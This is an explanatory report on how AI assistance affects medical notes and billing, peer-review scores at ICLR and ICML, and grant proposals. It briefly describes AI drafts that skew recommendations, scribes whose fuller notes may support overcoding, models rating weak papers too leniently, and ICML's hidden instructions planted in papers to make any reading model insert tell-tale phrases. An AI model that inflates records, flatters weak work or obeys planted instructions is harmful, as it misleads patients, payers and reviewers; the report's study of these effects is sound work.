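*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, finds earlier research inconclusive on whether time pressure increases automation bias. It identifies the difficulty of verifying an answer as another possible cause. Length alone can make a draft harder to verify. One of Sharma's surgeons called the AI answers a "maze of information", and the drafts in Chen's study were five times as long as the doctors' own replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of research on AI risks, concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface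 and how accountable people are for the result.

Reviewers may also relax when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers would check a better assistant less carefully, but patients could still be safer. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error and reviewers miss two-thirds of those errors, so about 13% of the replies they send are faulty. If a better assistant makes errors in only 2% of drafts and reviewers miss 90% of them, the share falls to 1.8%. But an assistant that makes fewer errors doesn't necessarily lean less. It can state no falsehoods and still recommend an appointment less often than the doctors would, and a reviewer who has learned to trust it has even less reason to check for that.

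## Have AI-drafted medical notes changed what hospitals record and bill?

Doctors ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients, but they keep much of the text that AI writes for their visit notes. After doctors adopt note-writing software, their billing per visit rises slightly compared with colleagues who don't use it. Researchers don't yet know whether the increase comes from more care, more accurate records or exaggerated ones.

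### From conversation to bill

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs. Medical coders then translate the note and other records into standard codes for diagnoses and services, and the insurer pays according to those codes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that AI tools that suggest codes are already widely used and that newer ones can assign codes on their own. It cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

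Coding intensity is how much illness and medical work the codes describe. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health explains that it can mean the number of diagnoses per visit or billing for a higher level of service. US codes for office visits run from level 1 to level 5, depending on the visit's complexity or length, and higher levels pay more.

Dashevsky (2026), in *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity*, describes a patient with a chronic cough, slightly low sodium and a recent change of diuretic. The doctor manages all three but might code only one. If her own note covered only the cough and supported level 3, a scribe's draft that also included the sodium and the diuretic might qualify the visit for level 4. The patient's care would be the same, and the fuller note would be more accurate. But if the doctor had mentioned the sodium in passing and done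 nothing about it, a similar note could support a level she hadn't earned.

Doctors check the note, but Dashevsky says most never see the final codes. They also leave much of the note unchanged. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot in which clinicians kept an average of 78% of the scribe's text, by the vendor's own measure. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* covers an Australian trial in which clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs unchanged. Many of those drafts were probably good, though some of the trial's outputs contained errors.

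### Doctors with and without a scribe

The most informative study of billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.2 million outpatient visits from January 2023 to April 2025, with 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe and 867 who didn't. It compares how the two groups' billing changed over time, which removes the effects of lasting differences between doctors and of trends that affected everyone.

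The study measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, uses to price services. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than expected from the other doctors' trend (95% interval 0.86 to 2.75). They also saw 0.80 more patients a week (0.05 to 1.56). UCSF reports these increases as 5.8% and 2.8%. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from extra visits, and the rest came from billing about 3% more per visit. This split is uncertain because the estimate for visits is imprecise.

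The study's direct estimate was 0.04 extra RVUs per visit. Suppose moving a visit up one billing level adds 0.6 RVUs, roughly Medicare's gap in physician work between levels 3 and 4. Then moving just one visit in 15 up a level would account for the whole increase. A doctor would hardly notice that in her own notes, but if each move added $25, a health system with a million visits a year would bill about $1.7 million more.

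Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other doctors' claims. UCSF suggests that the AI notes met insurers' standards, but this is weak evidence that the codes were right. The denial rate would not count an inflated code that an insurer paid as billed, and might not count one that it paid at a lower level. Insurers have also become stricter since the study's data ended. According to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims in October 2025, six months after that date.

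Doctors chose whether to adopt the scribe, and some may have done so because they already planned to see more patients. The two groups' billing moved in parallel before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study counted all visits by doctors with access to a scribe, including visits where they didn't use it, so the effect on visits with an AI-drafted note may be larger.

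A bigger study in *JAMA* in April 2026 used a similar design at five US hospitals. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* summarizes the results for more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes and 6,770 without. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half an extra patient a week. Their revenue rose by $167 a month, or just under $80 per extra visit. The revenue figure estimates what the extra visits earned, so it is weak evidence about coding. The two studies share several researchers, and the *JAMA* study's lead author has served on an AI advisory board for Augmedix, a scribe vendor.

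Figures from companies that sell scribes are much higher. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a health system where level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7% and level 5 visits by 5% after it adopted a scribe, which brought in an extra $1,004 per clinician per month. These figures come from a report that the vendor Suki distributes about its own product. The UCSF estimate works out to about $254 a month. Prices could explain part of the gap, because UCSF's figure uses Medicare rates, but vendors also have a reason to publicize their most successful customers.

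### Six health systems and a change in the rules

Trilliant Health, which sells healthcare market data, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Its *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports that the share of new-patient visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, though its figures for each system imply a slightly narrower range.

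| Health system | New patients, level 4 or 5 | Rise (points) | Established patients, level 4 or 5 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% to 64.8% | 13.5 | 59.8% to 67.2% | 7.4 |
| B | 42.9% to 57.6% | 14.7 | 40.9% to 52.7% | 11.8 |
| C | 60.5% to 80.0% | 19.5 | 65.3% to 72.9% | 7.6 |
| D | 44.5% to 63.7% | 19.2 | 50.4% to 60.2% | 9.8 |
| E | 47.5% to 67.0% | 19.5 | 56.6% to 64.6% | 8.0 |
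| F | 43.7% to 60.2% | 16.5 | 47.8% to 57.7% | 9.9 |

These increases are far too large to attribute to scribes alone. The analysis has no comparison group, and it starts years before scribes became common. In 2021, halfway through the period, the US also changed its rules for choosing a billing level. The old rules put more weight on how thoroughly a doctor documented the patient's history and physical exam, while the new ones rely on the complexity of her decisions or the total time she spent. A doctor who made a difficult decision but wrote a short note could therefore bill a higher level than before, even without AI.

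The 2021 revision also removed the lowest code for new patients. That change alone can't explain the increase, because Trilliant grouped that code with levels 2 and 3, and most of the affected visits would have moved to those levels.

Billing levels were also rising nationally. Trilliant's earlier research found that the level 4 code for established patients grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits to US physician offices between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point increase is close to the smallest increases for established patients at the six systems, even though it covers one year less than the table and leaves out level 5. For new patients, Trilliant gives a national figure only for urgent care centers, where level 4 visits rose by 6.6 points. The new-patient increases in the table are two to three times as large, but this comparison is weak evidence because urgent care is so different from a specialist's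 clinic.

Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, both under the new rules. Among established patients, the share billed at level 4 or 5 rose from 63.1% to 72.6% for mental and behavioral disorders, but only from 39.7% to 41.8% for skin diseases. The share fell among new patients with eye diseases. Scribes may have contributed to the increases, but doctors may also have taken several years to get used to the new rules.

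Trilliant considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This is a reasonable argument against deliberate fraud, but doctors across the country could bill too much without conspiring or intending to if a few vendors all designed their scribes to include every condition a patient mentions. Trilliant's chief research officer, Allison Oakes, acknowledges in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the effect depends on how companies tune the tools.

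### What insurers found in hospital stays

US hospitals usually receive one payment per admission, which is larger if they record complications or additional illnesses. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined these admissions for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, using claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others.

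Wennberg and colleagues tested whether patients were really sicker by looking at anemia after childbirth, which can follow heavy bleeding. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0% to 12.3%. The share with a blood transfusion, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis's share rose from 7.9% to 8.2%.

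The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. But better recording would explain a rise to about 8% more easily than a rise to 12.3%. Transfusions are also an imperfect test, because doctors often treat milder anemia with iron.

An audit of one hospital system provides more direct evidence of overcoding. The system recorded anemia in 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. When a Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer checked a set of these cases with an obstetrician, fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of admissions had a valid diagnosis, which is much closer to the 2022 rate. But the insurer chose this system because its growth was extreme, and insurers save money by showing that hospitals overcode.

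None of this establishes that AI caused the increase. Wennberg and colleagues inferred its role from surveys and press releases about hospitals adopting AI, and did not identify which hospitals in their data used it. They also cite studies that found severity codes rising from 2012 to 2019, when humans did most of the coding. Even if AI was responsible at some hospitals, the cause may have been software that searches lab results for billable diagnoses, rather than an AI scribe.

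The same problem affects the insurers' cost estimates. In March 2026 they put the national cost of more aggressive coding with AI at about $2.3 billion. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports a newer estimate of $942 million over two years for Blue Cross Blue Shield companies. Vendors reply that their tools correct years of incomplete documentation.

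Hospitals say their patients have become sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes this to an aging population, more chronic disease and the transfer of simpler cases to outpatient clinics. As evidence, it reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate this index from payment categories that depend on recorded diagnoses. More intensive coding would also raise the index, so the increase can't show whether patients are sicker.

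The association also notes that insurers benefit from intensive coding in private Medicare plans. It cites an estimate from a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, which linked upcoding to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. Insurers therefore have a reason to describe their members as sicker when the government is paying them than when a hospital is billing them.

### Better records or exaggerated ones?

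Four things could make billing rise after a hospital adopts scribes, and the evidence for them differs.

- **More visits.** Both studies with a comparison group found an increase, of 0.5 to 0.8 visits a week.
- **More services per visit.** A doctor with less typing to do might address another problem or perform another procedure. Holmgren and colleagues could not separate this from changes in coding.
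- **Correction of undercoding.** Doctors may now get paid for work that they always did but didn't write down. This is plausible, but no study here measured how often it happened.
- **Overcoding.** The claim describes more illness or work than the visit involved. The insurer's audit found this at one hospital system, without showing that AI caused it.

Better coding and overcoding look identical in claims data, since both raise the bill while care stays the same. To tell them apart, independent coders could listen to a random sample of recorded visits and assign their own codes without seeing the bill. Dai and colleagues recommend a related check, comparing recordings with signed notes. This isn't always possible because, as GAO points out, some AI scribes don't store recordings.

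Such a study should also count how often scribes lead to lower codes. Doctors sometimes bill too high a level without a scribe, so a tool that only corrected mistakes would lower some bills and raise others. If nearly all the corrections raised the code, the scribe would be fixing underbilling but leaving overbilling in place. Average billing would then be too high even if each correction was right.

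The sales pitch gives vendors little reason to look for errors that cost hospitals money. Abridge's *Ambient AI for Revenue Cycle*, a scribe company's product page, promises detail that "drives accurate risk adjustment, closes care gaps, and protects revenue". Hospital managers want that too. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*, a KLAS researcher describes a medical information chief who first praised scribes for bringing joy back to medicine and now wants them to deliver "coding uplift". (Advisory Board belongs to Optum, which is part of the insurance group UnitedHealth.)

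### What happens to the record afterward

A longer note can affect a patient's care after the insurer has paid. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a study that linked scribes to longer notes, and later doctors may rely on what those notes contain. A doctor who sees low sodium recorded in last year's note may check the patient's sodium before increasing the diuretic, but a doctor who sees anemia that the patient never had may order unnecessary tests. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports concerns that errors in AI notes are hard to detect and could lead to medical mistakes. Dai and colleagues suggest that fuller records could also lead to earlier treatment. Both the harm and the benefit are plausible, but the billing studies didn't measure patients' health.

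Managers may also draw the wrong conclusions from the totals. At the audited hospital system, a manager who saw recorded anemia rise eightfold could reasonably suspect a serious problem with bleeding after childbirth and reassign staff to address it, although most of the increase may have been a change in what was recorded, not in how many patients had anemia. This is an inference from the audit, which didn't examine how the hospital used its figures.

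Diagnoses also affect risk scores, which predict how much a patient's care will cost. The government pays private Medicare plans more for members with higher scores. Dai and colleagues cite a report from Abridge that diagnoses that count toward these scores rose by 14% per visit at one health system using its scribe. The extra money goes to the plan, and the hospital receives a share only if its contract with the plan provides for one. Medicare already reduces payments to offset intensive coding and could reduce them further if scores keep rising.

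Budgets have begun to reflect AI's expected effect on costs. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy PwC that the cost of care under US employer health plans will grow by 9% in 2027, with AI coding tools as the fastest-rising driver. Insurers who believe this forecast may raise premiums before anyone has measured how much AI added to costs.

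Some insurers are instead paying less for each visit, which can hurt doctors who never used a scribe. Suppose half of an insurer's clinics adopt scribes and bill 4% more, and the insurer cuts all its rates by about 2% to keep its total spending the same. Clinics with scribes still end up about 2% ahead, while those without lose about 2% for the same work. The Peterson institute warns that the clinics without scribes may be disproportionately small, rural and independent, though the hospital survey it cites covered predictive AI, not scribes.

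## Have AI-assisted reviews changed which research papers are accepted?

AI-assisted reviews give research papers slightly higher scores, on average, than other reviews of the same papers, and an early study linked them to more acceptances. But in 2026, a large conference randomly assigned papers to stricter or looser rules on AI use and accepted almost the same share of each group. These findings are compatible because the rules changed reviewers' behavior too little for the trial to reliably detect the small effect the other studies suggest.

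### From reviews to a decision

Most of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes the reviews and scores of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Machine learning conferences like this one judge full papers and are about as prestigious as journals.

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how ICLR decides which papers to accept. Reviewers bid for papers that match their expertise, and an algorithm usually assigns at least three reviewers to each paper. Each reviewer writes a report, scores the paper from 1 to 10 and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. A score of 5 is just below the bar for acceptance, and 6 is just above it. After the authors reply, a more senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision in a "meta-review". Senior area chairs and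 program chairs then compare these recommendations across the conference and make the final decisions.

Authors don't learn who reviewed their paper, but the area chair knows. In its *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, ICLR says that reviewers must disclose any use of a language model and are responsible for what it produces. (Abdulhai and colleagues say ICLR forbids AI-generated reviews, which goes further than this statement.) Holding reviewers responsible in this way is a form of per-output review, because a known person is responsible for each assisted text.

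Most reviewers say they take this seriously. In the ICML survey by Kim and colleagues, 84% of reviewers who had used a language model said they read its output very or extremely carefully, and 83% stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. But as with the risk score in the bus-repair memo, ordinary disagreement can hide a shift in a reviewer's score even if she stands behind every claim. In 2014 another large conference, NeurIPS, had two committees judge some of the same papers. They reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, as Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

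### Slightly higher scores

Reviewers began using AI soon after the release of ChatGPT. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models may have written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.

Russo Latona and colleagues then looked for effects on scores and decisions. They ran all 28,028 ICLR 2024 reviews through GPTZero and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted, after subtracting the roughly 1.7% false-alarm rate they found in reviews from before ChatGPT. When a paper had both AI-assisted and other reviews, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19).

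To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The remaining reviewers' scores had to be identical within each pair. Papers with an assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and borderline papers were 4.9 points more likely. About 2,600 papers had exactly one assisted review, so if those reviews caused the difference, about 80 papers were accepted because of them.

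An increase of 3.1 percentage points in acceptance seems too large for such a small difference in scores. Papers had nearly four reviews each, so an extra 0.14 points from one reviewer raises the average by less than 0.04. If ICLR accepted every paper above a fixed average, acceptance would rise by about one percentage point. The estimate may be high by chance, since its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.8. AI-assisted reviews may also have persuaded area chairs in ways that scores don't capture, or the paired papers may have differed in quality despite their matching scores.

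AI use had grown by the time of ICLR 2026. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025), writing for the AI-detection company Pangram Labs, classed about a fifth of some 70,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues, who also ran the essay studies described earlier, studied about 9,000 papers that each had one review Pangram classed as fully human and one it classed as fully AI-generated. They state in their abstract that the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in their results are 4.43 for AI-generated reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a gap of 0.30.

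They also had GPT-4o label the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability (whether a method still works on larger problems). If area chairs follow such reviews, a confusing paper with thorough experiments might be accepted ahead of a clear paper with an important idea, even if average scores stay the same.

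Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in ICLR and NeurIPS reviews up to 2025. Their paper, *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, reports that reviews focused more on clarity and less on originality and replicability after ChatGPT's release, and that these changes were more obvious in AI-assisted reviews. The two studies cover different years and use different detectors. Wu's team looked for any AI assistance, whereas Abdulhai's chose reviews that seemed wholly AI-generated. The criteria that AI-assisted reviews emphasize may therefore depend on which model reviewers use and how much of the review they leave to it.

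### Leniency toward weak papers

Reviewers who use AI might favor papers written with AI assistance. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, tested this with papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They counted a paper or review as assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a model had produced more than 15% of it. Assisted reviews scored unassisted papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and assisted papers 0.63 points higher, which looks like favoritism.

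Most of the apparent favoritism disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. AI-assisted reviews scored unassisted papers 0.24 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher. The difference between the two could be chance (p = 0.058). The researchers also set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. For papers that reviewer scored 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted ones. For stronger papers, the gap was close to zero. AI-assisted papers were nearly three times as common among the weakest papers as among the strongest, which made leniency toward weak papers look like favoritism toward AI-assisted ones.

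This pattern should limit the effect on decisions, because an extra half point rarely gets a paper accepted if it is far below the acceptance threshold. Assisted reviews agreed with the final decision 74% of the time, compared with 78% for unassisted ones. Area chairs may have discounted the assisted reviews, or the other reviewers may have outweighed them.

The leniency may come from the models. When Sharma's team had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers by itself, it gave almost all of them a 6 or 7. Its scores for unassisted papers were 1.6 points higher than those of human reviewers. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues found in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) that GPT-5-mini also overrated weak papers, though it agreed better with human reviewers on strong ones.

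Real AI-assisted reviews were lenient by 0.24 points, about 15% of GPT-4o's leniency. If reviewers started from scores like GPT-4o's, their own judgment removed most of the leniency but not all of it. The comparison overstates how much they removed if many reviewers used AI only for wording and never saw a score from it.

### Detector errors and who uses AI

All these comparisons depend on telling assisted reviews from unassisted ones. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on human reviews from 2017 or earlier and on AI versions they made. The detector Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated ones. But it also gave the label "AI" to 3.1% of the human-written reviews that a model had only polished.

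Even if 40% of ICLR's reviewers had polished their reviews this way, that error would add only about one percentage point to the 21% estimate. A review is harder to classify when the reviewer notes down her own judgments and has a model write them up, because a detector that labels it AI-generated is correct only about the prose. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes reviews in which AI played only a partial role.

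Random detector errors would make the score gap between AI-assisted and other reviews look smaller than it is, because they put some reviews in the wrong group. But the errors may not be random. If a detector flags polite, balanced prose more often, and polite reviewers give higher scores, its errors create part of the measured gap.

Comparing reviews of the same paper also doesn't remove differences between reviewers. Wu and colleagues found that the changes in reviews since ChatGPT were especially strong among reviewers with low confidence. In the data from Sharma and colleagues, assisted reviewers of unassisted papers were slightly less confident than others (3.61 against 3.66 out of 5). A reviewer who is unsure about a topic may use AI and also hesitate to give a harsh score. Her review would then be assisted and lenient even if the assistant had no effect on her.

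### Two randomized trials

Random assignment avoids this problem. ICLR used it in 2025 to test a limited kind of assistance, AI feedback on reviews that people had already written. Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose half of about 45,000 reviews to receive it. An hour after a reviewer submitted her report, a system of five language models pointed out vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. The system had no access to her scores and didn't suggest new criticisms, and she could ignore the feedback.

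About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reports, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Changes in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. Given the group sizes, the 95% interval for that difference is about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The feedback therefore improved reviews without detectably shifting scores or acceptance rates, but the trial could have missed a rise in acceptance of up to three points.

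The 2026 trial at ICML compared the two policies described earlier: a conservative one that banned language models and a permissive one that allowed help with reading and polishing. Even the permissive policy forbade reviewers to ask a model to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review. Kim and colleagues randomized both papers and reviewers, without overriding anyone's stated preference:

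- **Papers.** The authors of 16,877 papers accepted review under either policy. The researchers switched a random tenth of these papers (1,686) to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one.
- **Reviewers.** Some reviewers were willing to follow either policy and had only papers that allowed both. The researchers randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. In all, 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group.

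The table shows the results for papers. The intervals for acceptance, scores and confidence are calculated from the group sizes and test results that Kim's team reports.

| Outcome | Conservative | Permissive | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | −0.5 points (−2.7 to 1.7) |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) |
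| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 250 (204 to 296) |
| Area chairs' rating of review quality, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) |

The comparison of reviewers gave similar results. On the same paper, reviewers under the permissive policy gave scores 0.002 points higher than those under the conservative one (−0.067 to 0.071). They wrote 199 characters more, but area chairs did not rate their reviews higher. In the comparison of papers, the small gain in rated quality fell by half after the researchers adjusted for review length, so area chairs may partly have rewarded longer reviews.

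A fifth or more of reviewers admitted using a language model despite the ban. ICML had hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers under the ban, for any model that read the file to include two particular phrases in the review. It caught only about 1.5% of reviews this way. ICML rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who it found had broken the ban.

Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 24% said they had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. The policy forbade all of these uses. One survey respondent admitted they had sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

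### Why a real effect could look like zero

Many reviewers ignored the ban, which reduced the difference in AI use between the two policies. Kim's team ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classed 52.2% of the reviews as human-written for papers under the conservative policy and 37.0% for papers under the permissive one. AI use therefore differed by only about 15 percentage points. If AI use raised each score by 0.25 points, as Sharma's results suggest, the average scores under the two policies would differ by only about 0.04 points (0.15 × 0.25).

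This estimate needs two corrections. The 52.2% figure includes non-randomized papers whose authors had insisted on the ban. Among papers the researchers randomly switched to the conservative policy, Pangram classed 58.8% of reviews as human-written, which makes the gap in AI use larger. The scoring scales also differ. ICLR's scores span nine points (1 to 10) and ICML's span five (1 to 6), so 0.25 points at ICLR correspond to about 0.14 at ICML.

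| Comparison | Human-written, conservative | Human-written, permissive | Expected difference in score | Same, on ICML's scale | Measured difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52.2% | 37.0% | 0.04 | 0.02 | Not randomized |
| Randomized papers | 58.8% | 37.0% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) |
| Randomized reviewers | 48.2% | 35.4% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.07) |

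Both intervals include zero, but they also include the difference expected if AI use had the effect Sharma's team found. The comparison of papers had only about a 35% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. If the researchers had switched half of the eligible papers instead of a tenth, the chance would have been about 75%.

A difference of 0.03 could still matter. If ICML accepted every paper above a fixed average score, and the averages followed a bell curve, a 0.03 increase would raise the acceptance rate by about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly 200 of the 15,191 papers under the permissive policy. ICML accepted a slightly smaller share of these papers than of those under the ban, but the interval for that difference extends to a rise of 1.7 points.

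The calculation assumes that Sharma's 0.25-point difference was caused by AI use and not by which reviewers choose to use AI. It also assumes that Pangram makes similar errors under both policies and that its categories match Sharma's. The sample of reviews was small, so the 22-point gap in AI use among randomized papers could be from about 12 to 31 points.

The most doubtful assumption is that all AI use affects scores equally. The ban could change the behavior only of reviewers willing to obey it. Those who would have a model do the whole review probably did so under either policy, so their effect cancels out in the comparison. Much of the extra AI use under the permissive policy was probably polishing and help with reading, which should affect scores less than delegating the whole review, so the expected difference may be even smaller than 0.03. The ICLR studies, by contrast, include the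 heaviest users.

### How large could the effect be?

The trial makes a large effect very unlikely. If AI use raised scores by one point on ICLR's scale, as Abdulhai's abstract suggests, the two groups of randomized papers would differ by about 0.12 points at ICML, which is well outside the interval. Under the same assumptions, the trial rules out an effect above roughly 0.4 points on ICLR's scale.

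The ICML result also casts doubt on the 3.1-point rise in acceptance found at ICLR 2024. ICML papers had about 3.8 reviews each, so the permissive policy added about 0.8 assisted reviews per paper. If each one raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, ICML's acceptance rate would have been about 2.6 points higher under the permissive policy, but the upper end of the ICML interval is 1.7 points. A smaller effect would fit both studies, since the interval for ICLR 2024 extends down to 0.4 points.

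The trial compared two groups of papers at a conference, and AI had already helped with a large share of the reviews in both groups. It therefore can't show what would happen if reviewers stopped using AI or left everything to it. If AI had raised scores equally in both groups, the comparison would not detect the increase.

Area chairs' decisions may also have masked a difference between the groups. Area chairs read several reviews of each paper and can discount one that seems too generous, so a small shift in scores may not change the final decision. But ICML gave them no specific guidance on AI, and 47% of the area chairs who answered the survey had used a language model in their work. Nearly half of those who described their use mentioned combining reviewers' views. Any bias this introduced could affect papers under both policies.

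At ICLR, Sharma and colleagues found signs of AI use in 49% of the meta-reviews that area chairs wrote in 2025. Across 2024 and 2025, papers with an AI-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers with similar scores and an unassisted one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers from 2025, it recommended accepting 19% of them, whereas ICLR had accepted 47%, so the area chairs don't seem to have been copying a model's recommendations. They may instead be more likely to use AI when they write up an acceptance.

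Acceptance rates can also stay similar while different kinds of papers get in. If reviewers who use AI reward thorough experiments and overlook unclear writing, some papers will replace others. ICML could check this by having experts rate a sample of the randomized papers for clarity and importance, without telling them each paper's review policy or decision. If clarity mattered less for acceptance under the permissive policy, AI use would have changed which papers got in, even though ICML accepted about as many.

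## Have AI-assisted applications changed whom organizations fund and hire?

AI-assisted applications may have changed whom organizations fund and hire, but there is stronger evidence that the applications themselves have changed. At two US science agencies, grant proposals with more signs of AI writing were more similar to projects the agencies had recently funded. At one agency, these proposals were also funded slightly more often. On a large freelance platform, a cover letter tailored to the job no longer predicted good work after AI writing tools spread.

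In all these cases, applicants supervise the assistants. Each applicant can check that her own application is accurate, but the organization chooses from all the applications together.

### Same reviewers, different applications

An organization's choices can shift even if its own staff never use AI. A panel can fund only what applicants propose, so if assistants steer many applicants toward conventional projects, a panel with unchanged standards will fund more of those projects.

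Applications can also become less informative. Suppose the transport authority advertises for analysts and interviews the 10% of applicants with the best letters. If letter quality has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, and both follow bell curves, the interviewees will on average be 0.88 standard deviations more able than the whole group of applicants. If weaker writers then start using assistants and the correlation falls to 0.2, that advantage shrinks to 0.35 standard deviations, even though the managers read as carefully as before.

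### Closer to last year's grants

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two large research universities gave them the abstracts of about 5,700 confidential proposals, including failed ones, with start dates from 2021 to 2025. The researchers also used the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards from the same years.

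To estimate AI use, the researchers took 6,000 of each agency's abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then rewrite it from those points. They then counted how often each word appeared in the human and AI sentences. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 10 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 2.8 of every 1,000 sentences in a new set of proposals, about 20% of those sentences are probably AI-written (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8). The real calculation finds the share of AI sentences that best fits the frequencies of many words together. Grants from 2023 onward fell into two groups, one with almost no AI sentences and the other centered on about 10% to 15%.

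The researchers also measured semantic distinctiveness, or how far a grant's content is from what the agency already funds. They represented each abstract as an embedding and calculated its average cosine distance from all the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked each year's grants from 0 (closest to earlier awards) to 100 (farthest).

The table compares grants with high AI use (the 75th percentile) to grants with low AI use (the 25th). The estimates compare each scientist's grants with one another and adjust for field, year and amount of money.

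| High compared with low AI use | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | about 5 percentiles lower | about 4 percentiles lower |
| Chance that a proposal wins funding | no detectable difference | about 4 points higher |
| Publications in the first one or two years | no detectable difference | about 5% more |
| Highly cited publications | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

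A fall of five percentiles would move a grant from the 50th percentile to the 45th. Percentiles within a year always average 50, so such a fall doesn't show that either agency's grants have become more conventional as a whole. To test that, we would need to compare the unranked distances from one year to the next.

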